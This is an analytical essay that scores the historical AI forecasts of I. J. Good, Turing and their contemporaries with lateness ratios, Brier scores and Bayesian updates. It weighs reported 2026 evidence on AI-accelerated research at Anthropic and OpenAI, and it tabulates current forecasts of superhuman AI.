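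Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also objected that robots cannot handle objects as well as an untrained eight-year-old. These are weak objections to an ultraintelligent machine, because Good compared machines with people only in intellectual activities. Learning a new skill from 20 hours of practice might count as an intellectual activity, but handling objects would not.

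People also did part of the work in November's successes. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a physicist's proposal about quantum gravity, which took him months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian who used the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. In both cases a person decided what was worth asking. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) reports that many people who follow AI research think "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas, is the main thing people still do better. If they are right, a sceptic applying the challenge rule could name AI research, which is also the activity Good's argument depends on.

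### Machines improving machines

Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin when an ultraintelligent machine designed a better one. Companies have already started using machines that fall short of his definition to design better ones, under human supervision.

Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Both companies made their own measurements. However, Help Net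 Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed a person to step in.

Neither figure shows how much faster the machines are improving. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and conceded that it might plausibly have passed that mark.

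The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and included models that Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

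METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. At twice the old pace, half of current progress is extra, and 80 per cent of that half is 40 per cent of the total. If METR's guess is right, Anthropic would still make about 60 per cent of its present progress without the help of its own AI.

The doubling is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods of analysis. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have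 been unusually slow. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because the answers came from informal polls and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had already noted that the sample was small and that people have difficulty judging such gains.

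### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A doubled pace of progress does not by itself show an intelligence explosion, which depends on r, the ratio of each generation's gain to the gain before it. If each new model's gain is 0.9 times the last one's, but the model takes half as long to build, progress per year becomes 1.8 times as fast, even though r is below 1 and the total gain approaches a limit. METR's figure measures progress per year, so it is consistent with either an explosion or a burst that runs out.

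Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sets out the arguments on both sides. The technology writer Ramez Naam holds that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each gain in ability brings a smaller gain in speed but takes far more computing and money. He wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. That claim has been hard to maintain since METR's report, but his other arguments stand. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would hold r down.

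The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, because results in AI research can be checked, as they can in mathematics. Researchers can tell whether a change to a model has helped, so they can give a machine thousands of rounds of practice. In such fields, machines have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. The argument is strongest for small experiments, because testing an idea on the largest models takes too much time and computing power for a machine to practise thousands of times.

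METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle to faster progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in the conclusion. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of obstacles from the published report.

Good's mechanism is therefore partly at work, and the lenient rule remains unmet. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions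 matched his own, but did not say whether this was one of them.

### Who thinks it has arrived

Some of the industry's leaders say that the event Good described has already happened. By August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared that the singularity, the point at which machine progress outpaces people, had arrived. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), two South African experts agreed on how to test this claim but disagreed about the result. Elon Musk announced superintelligence on 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), his post did not name the model or offer evidence, and LeCun's remarks about driving were a reply to him.

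Much of the disagreement is about definitions. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people at most mental tasks, though Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* notes that the meaning has shifted since the term spread beyond technical papers. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. Good's standard was higher than AGI, since a machine could match most people at most tasks and still do worse than the best person in hundreds of fields.

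### Current dates

No current forecast uses Good's definition. The closest is the AI Futures Project's "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a system that could automate all white-collar work. After METR's November report, the project's forecasters gave it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 |
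| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| AI experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The Metaculus date comes from the site's list of questions on AGI (July 2026). The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's dates differ from the others partly because it set a high bar, a machine better than nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical.

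The age of the forecasts explains some of it too. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 until METR's report led him to change his forecast to 2027. The experts and superforecasters answered months before that report and the Riemann proof. They may also lean towards caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

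That record covers a short period in which progress sped up, so it is a poor basis for predicting a slowdown. The blogger thezvi, who takes the dangers very seriously, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent. Forecasts that it will happen in the next two years also assume that nobody will deliberately slow the work, though several company heads have proposed doing so.

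### What the machine costs

In 1962, Good estimated that the whole project would cost roughly $550 million to $55 billion in today's money. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

The comparison is rough because much of the equipment serves customers, the four companies are not one project, and the total leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic spend themselves. But a project that used a thirteenth of that year's spending would exceed the top of Good's range. Unless somebody finds a much cheaper method, his estimate will prove too low.

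Good estimated that imitating a brain cell by cell would cost $100 billion, a little over $1 trillion today, and doubted that anyone would pay so much. That figure has turned out to be closer to the scale of the effort, since the four companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.1 trillion. Good was wrong about what people would pay, perhaps because he did not foresee that machines well short of ultraintelligence would earn money.

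### The verdict on each date

| Forecast | Deadline | At the deadline | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959, useful artificial brain, plain reading | 1972 to 1989, if by 2059 | Missed | Met since about 2023 |
| 1959, useful artificial brain at the critical size | 1972 to 1989, if by 2059 | Missed | Open until June 2059 |
| 1962, machine at Newton's level and explosive progress in science | 1978, or 1986 with a margin | Missed | Not met |
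| 1962, cost of that machine | None | – | Open, probably too low |
| 1965, ultraintelligent machine | End of 2000 | Missed | Not met |
| 1965, a billion pulses a second | End of 1980 | Missed | Met in 2000 |
| 1970, ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed | Not met |

Every one of Good's dates that has passed was too early. His 1965 forecast is 26 years late, and the range he gave in 1970 ended 22 years ago. His 1962 forecast is 48 years late. Progress in mathematics has begun to resemble what he described, but no machine yet does science in general as well as the leading scientists.

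Good's undated forecast about the machine's design looks better so far. Every leading system of 2026 is a very large artificial neural network running on thousands of processors at once, as he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be.

On a plain reading of his 1959 guess, Good was right that a really useful artificial brain was more likely than not within a hundred years. Since about 2023, people have regularly paid for language models that translate, write programs and answer questions, and developers did not build a separate machine for each job. But that was about 64 years after the lecture appeared in print, more than twice the 30 years at the upper end of his range.

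Good also thought that a machine would be really useful only when it was nearly able to design a better one. The useful machine came first, at least three years ago. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the gap between the useful machine and one that can design a better machine will still be small compared with a century. If the experts who forecast 2050 are right, the gap will be a generation, and it will end only nine years before Good's limit of June 2059.

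## How to judge the forecasters from these results

Turing and Good both missed their deadlines. To judge them, we also need to know how late the event came, how confident each man was, and how well their contemporaries did on similar questions.

### Measuring lateness

The simplest measure divides the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed for it:

lateness ratio = years elapsed / years forecast

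A ratio of 1 means the event came on time. Turing allowed fifty years for a machine that took seventy-five, so his ratio is 1.5. Good's machines have not arrived, so his ratios are minimums that grow every year. The last column of the table gives his ratios if they arrive in 2050.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years elapsed | Ratio | Ratio if met in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950, five-minute game | 50 | 75 (met in 2025) | 1.50 | – |
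| Good, 1959, artificial brain at the critical size | 20 | 67 so far | 3.35 | 4.55 |
| Good, 1962, machine at Newton's level | 16 | 64 so far | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| Good, 1965, ultraintelligent machine | 35 | 61 so far | 1.74 | 2.43 |
| Good, 1970, ultraintelligent machine | 24 | 56 so far | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The 1965 row makes Good's forecast look more accurate than it was. He gave 2000 as the date by which the machine would probably exist, so his central estimate must have been earlier. If it was 1990, the ratio is already 2.44.

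It is fairer to measure a forecast's error as a ratio than in years, because being ten years out is worse in a forecast of 16 years than in one of 50. Good also used a ratio when he gave his first guess as 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Turing's forecast was off by exactly that factor. Good's is already off by a factor of about 3.4, which is 1.5 cubed.

A lower ratio does not by itself make Turing the better judge, because the ratio doesn't account for difficulty. Turing's machine had to fool ordinary people three times in ten, while Good's had to outdo everyone at every intellectual task.

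### Scoring the probabilities

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published the most widely used score for probability forecasts in 1950, the year of Turing's paper. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, then

Brier score = (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

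When an event does not happen, the score is the square of the probability the forecaster gave it. Good's "more probable than not" therefore scored worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 per cent. If he meant 60 per cent, he scored 0.36. His 1970 forecast probably did worse, since it seems to imply a 74 per cent chance by the end of 2000, which scores 0.55.

Turing's "I believe" cannot be scored because he attached no probability to it. Any score would also depend on the date chosen for the test. Suppose that in 1950 a believer gave Turing's event a 70 per cent chance of happening by 2000 and a 90 per cent chance by 2025, while a doubter gave it 10 and 20 per cent. In 2000 the doubter scores better, with 0.01 against 0.49 (lower is better). In 2025 the believer scores better, with 0.01 against 0.64, and also has the better average over both dates, 0.25 against 0.33. Scoring Turing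 only at his own deadline therefore favours the doubter.

Good proposed a different rule in 1952, based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. Someone who calls an event impossible scores 1 under Brier's rule if it happens, but gets an infinitely bad score under Good's.

### What one miss proves

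A Brier score means little until a forecaster has made many forecasts. Weather forecasters soon make hundreds, but Good made only one forecast of machine intelligence that gave a probability and whose date has passed. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that one result should change our opinion of him.

Suppose that a reader in 2000 thinks it equally likely that Good was a sound judge of dates and that he was an over-optimistic one. When a sound judge gives something a 60 per cent chance, it fails to happen 40 per cent of the time. Suppose that when an optimist does so, it fails to happen 80 per cent of the time. After the miss,

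odds that Good was sound = 1 × (0.40 / 0.80) = 1/2

or one to two. The reader's confidence in Good falls from 50 to 33 per cent. In the units of Hut 8, the miss is worth 3 decibans against him.

The result hardly changes if we assume a worse optimist. Even if none of the optimist's forecasts came true, the reader's confidence in Good would fall only to 29 per cent. The miss would have counted for much more if Good had claimed to be 90 per cent sure, because a sound judge who is 90 per cent sure is wrong only one time in ten. The reader's confidence in him would then have dropped to 11 per cent.

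Four independent misses of the first kind would bring it down to 6 per cent, but Good's four were not independent. All four dates depended on the belief that the main discovery was only a decade or two away, and because that belief was wrong, all of them were likely to fail. Together they count against him more than a single miss would, but less than four independent misses would.

### Other forecasters of the period

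Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of AI research, made the best-known forecasts of the time. Simon delivered them at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, in an address printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that computer programs would become a normal form for theories in psychology (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

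The next table compares the first two with other forecasts that Muehlhauser traced to their original sources. Marvin Minsky, the critic of the Loebner Prize, was one of the most optimistic early researchers. J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist and computer scientist.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997; ratio 4.0 |
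| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest; ratio 3.9 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Not met; ratio at least 3.3 |
| Licklider, 1960 | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance | 1980 | Right only as an earliest date |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime | 2016, when Minsky died | Not met; ratio at least 1.2 |
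| Minsky, 1967 | Few kinds of intellectual work remain beyond machines | About 1997, a generation later | Arguably met by now; ratio about 2 |

Good's ratios are much like Simon's, so Good was a typical optimist of his day. Turing did better than anyone else in the table except Minsky, whose 1961 forecast used the word "may" and so was hard to prove wrong.

But the ratios fall almost steadily as the time allowed grows, from four for Simon and Newell's ten years to about two for Minsky's thirty and 1.5 for Turing's fifty. This is mostly because the forecasts all date from the same twenty years, and most of the events have happened only recently or not at all. The wait has therefore been between 55 and 75 years in nearly every case, so whoever allowed the most time was bound to have the best ratio. Turing probably chose fifty years because it was a round number, so his good ratio may owe something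 to luck.

Simon never accepted that he had failed. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of e-mails, he called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not explain why. The successes he could have cited, machines winning at chess and proving a new theorem, took forty years rather than the ten he had predicted.

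Muehlhauser thinks Simon's 1960 sentence looks less extreme in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving machinery or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage determines who does a job that both people and machines could do, so the context softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

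Licklider was more cautious. He took the date of 1980 from an Air Force study group and concluded that people and computers would have about fifteen good years of close partnership before then, although the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Good also expected a partnership, and that partnership describes the mathematics of 2026 quite well. But Licklider's range is so wide that almost nothing could have proved him wrong.

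### The poll of 1972

A poll is a better guide to what the field as a whole expected than the forecasts of famous individuals. Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had also been at Bletchley Park, reported such a poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). It covered sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question was how long it would be before a computer showed intelligence at the level of an adult human.

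According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent of respondents expected a computer to match an adult across the board within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent in more than fifty. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second group's in 2022, and no computer had done so by then. So 42 per cent were right, at a time when the most quoted researchers were promising success within a generation.

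The poll has weaknesses. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts of AI, says that Michie described little of the method and may not have run the poll himself. It also reports that almost all participants expected a wait of more than twenty years, which does not fit the 27 per cent. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and notes that they apparently had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. The pollsters do not seem to have asked how sure respondents were.

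Even so, the poll makes Good look more optimistic than his colleagues. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 22 years after the poll, but only about a quarter of the respondents expected even human-level intelligence by 1992. He was less unusual in worrying about control. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

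Michie himself offered no forecast, because he thought that there was no objective basis for one.

### The sceptics

The optimists' critics doubted different things, and some denied that machines could ever think. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas based his argument on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas held that people can see the statement is true, so a machine can never equal a mind. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reply that he assumed a real program would behave like a perfect logician rather than like a person, who can live with contradictions. The librarian Mortimer Taube used the same theorem in a 1961 book and added that translation needs intuition, which he said computers cannot have. People now pay for translations by language models, so Taube was wrong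 about translation at least.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, attacked the methods of the day in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but was impressed, and judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that digital computers could not do something when he meant that they could not do it with the hand-written rules of the 1960s. Turing's view was close to this narrower claim, since he had also doubted that people could write the whole program by hand.

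Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has perhaps the best record of the period. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components share each function and no single part has an easily described job. That is close to how a neural network operates. Two years later he called work on simulated nerve cells important, but correctly did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two". He also thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

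Shannon's forecasts had flaws too. He expected remarkable advances from programs built on rules of thumb, but those programs did worse than he hoped. His phrase "a long way" is too vague to score. Still, he expected machine intelligence to develop in much the same way as Good did, and he did not promise that it would come soon.

### Studies of past forecasts

Muehlhauser's 2016 study is one of two that have tried to draw general lessons from old forecasts of AI. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up the original forecasts, and asked whether he would have believed them at the time. He concluded that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers exaggerate it. He guessed that he might have shared the excitement after fifteen hours of reading, but would probably have agreed with Shannon after forty.

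Muehlhauser's main point was that his collection of forecasts was too narrow to support strong conclusions, since most of them came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists and a single series of interviews. He also called his search incomplete and unsystematic, and admitted that he could not know what it was like to read Dreyfus without knowing the next fifty years. He sorted 65 forecasts into four groups of 5, 18, 23 and 29, which add up to 75. The last figure is probably a slip for 19, because the first three groups would then make up the 70 per cent that he states elsewhere.

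Armstrong and Sotala took a statistical approach. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, had gathered 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent machine, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

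They then tested two popular theories. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away. About a third of the predictions did fall in that range, far more than in any other. Three of Good's four waiting times (20, 16 and 24 years) are also in that range, but Turing's fifty years is not.

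Armstrong and Sotala's explanation was that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody who forecasts the first thinking machine gets such feedback. They also distinguished progress by hard work, which managers can schedule, from progress that needs a new idea, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could predict a date for. Good's plan needed new ideas at its first step, a machine as clever as a lizard, and Armstrong and Sotala listed his 1962 date among those based simply on feeling.

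Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' dates look just like other people's, was unsound. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. They had taken the column to show whether an expert had made a prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. Good was one of five people who appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong redid the figures, 54 per cent of researchers working on general machine intelligence had predicted a wait of ten to twenty-five years, against 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of people outside these fields and futurism.

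They also found that the fifteen predictions that had already failed had waiting times much like those of the rest. This comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its deadline fell before then, so a 1965 forecast for the year 2100 could not be among the failures. These criticisms don't undermine the evidence that forecasters favour a wait of about twenty years, which suggests that Good's early dates owed more to habit than to evidence.

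### The forecasts people remember

*AI timeline predictions* points out that people in the early days of computing were very willing to call AI impossible, but that they do not appear on its graphs because "impossible" is not a date. This omission excludes Lucas and Taube and makes the period look more optimistic than it was.

People are also more likely to publish a surprising belief than an ordinary one, and editors are more likely to print it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates, very roughly, that this makes forecasts in public statements earlier than those in surveys by less than a decade. Who enters the field may have a larger effect, because people who expect thinking machines soon are more likely to try to build them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this bias is on the order of decades.

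Both effects probably shaped the picture of the 1960s. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds six public predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the 30-year median of the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁶, or less than 2 per cent. Yet the 1972 poll, with ten times as many people, shows no such optimism, since its median answer was fifty years.

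The most extreme quotation of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found several errors in the article, such as giving Turing's first name as Ronald. It would be unfair to count the quotation against Minsky.

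Selection also affects which forecasts we remember from Good's era. Writers repeat his 1965 sentence because he defined his machine in one memorable line and gave the most dramatic reason for caring about it, but they rarely quote the computer scientists who ticked "more than fifty years".

### Arguments and dates

*Conversable Economist* takes Simon and Newell's mistake as a sign that the most imaginative experts may be so excited by progress that they underestimate the difficulties, but not as proof that later optimism is unfounded. Some sceptics go further and conclude that such experts' ideas deserve little attention.

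A missed date does not by itself weaken the argument made alongside it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the existence of an ultraintelligent machine and does not depend on when anyone builds it, so it was no weaker when the year 2000 passed without one. Its weak point is the size of each successive gain, which does not depend on dates either. Turing's reasons for teaching a machine instead of programming it by hand were also independent of his fifty-year forecast.

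Readers who accept the forecasters' ideas but not their dates cannot fix the dates with a single correction. If a reader in 1970 had tripled every optimist's waiting time, Simon and Newell's chess champion would have been due in 1987, ten years too early, and Turing's machine in 2100, seventy-five years too late.

The optimists were right about the direction of most of the events in the table, as their defenders reply, since these have happened or look much nearer than they did. But forecasters deserve credit for this only in proportion to the number of people who disagreed. Forecasting that computers would improve was easier than forecasting, as Good did, that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network working in parallel. Within a few years Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on the limits of simple networks, and funding for neural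 network research fell to almost nothing.

If a sound judge had a 50 per cent chance of backing neural networks in 1965 and a poor judge had only a 20 per cent chance, that forecast adds 4 decibans in Good's favour, slightly more than he lost by missing 2000. The percentages are guesses, and the credit is provisional until somebody builds the machine, but a score based only on the missed date would leave out the evidence from his forecast of the design.

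### How much weight their judgement earns

Good's dates deserve very little weight. They were earlier than most of the field's, they were wrong by a factor of at least two on any fair reading, and he never explained why the wait would be as long as he predicted. He did learn something from events, since his central date in 1970 was sixteen years later than in 1962, but he did not become much less certain. His upper limit was 1.5 times his central estimate in 1959 and 1.4 times in 1970 (34 years against 24).

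Good's opinions about what would matter have lasted better than his dates. He identified machine design as the activity to watch, and said the benefits depended on keeping the machine under control. Readers can assess those arguments without trusting his dates.

Turing's dates deserve a little more weight than Good's, though not as much as "nearly right" suggests. He forecast an easier event, gave a round figure, and was wrong about how much computation the event would require. The date in his paper, 2000, was too early, and the one in his broadcast, 2052, was too late. The machines of 2025 and 2026 arrived about halfway between them, although the two dates were for different versions of the game. Turing deserves most credit for saying in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind, which Good never said so plainly about his own dates.

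Both men would have done better with much wider margins. For Good's first guess of twenty years to cover even the present, he would have needed a range of at least six to sixty-seven years, a factor of 3.35 either way. John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, came to a similar view in 1977, when he said that AI would take between five and 500 years.
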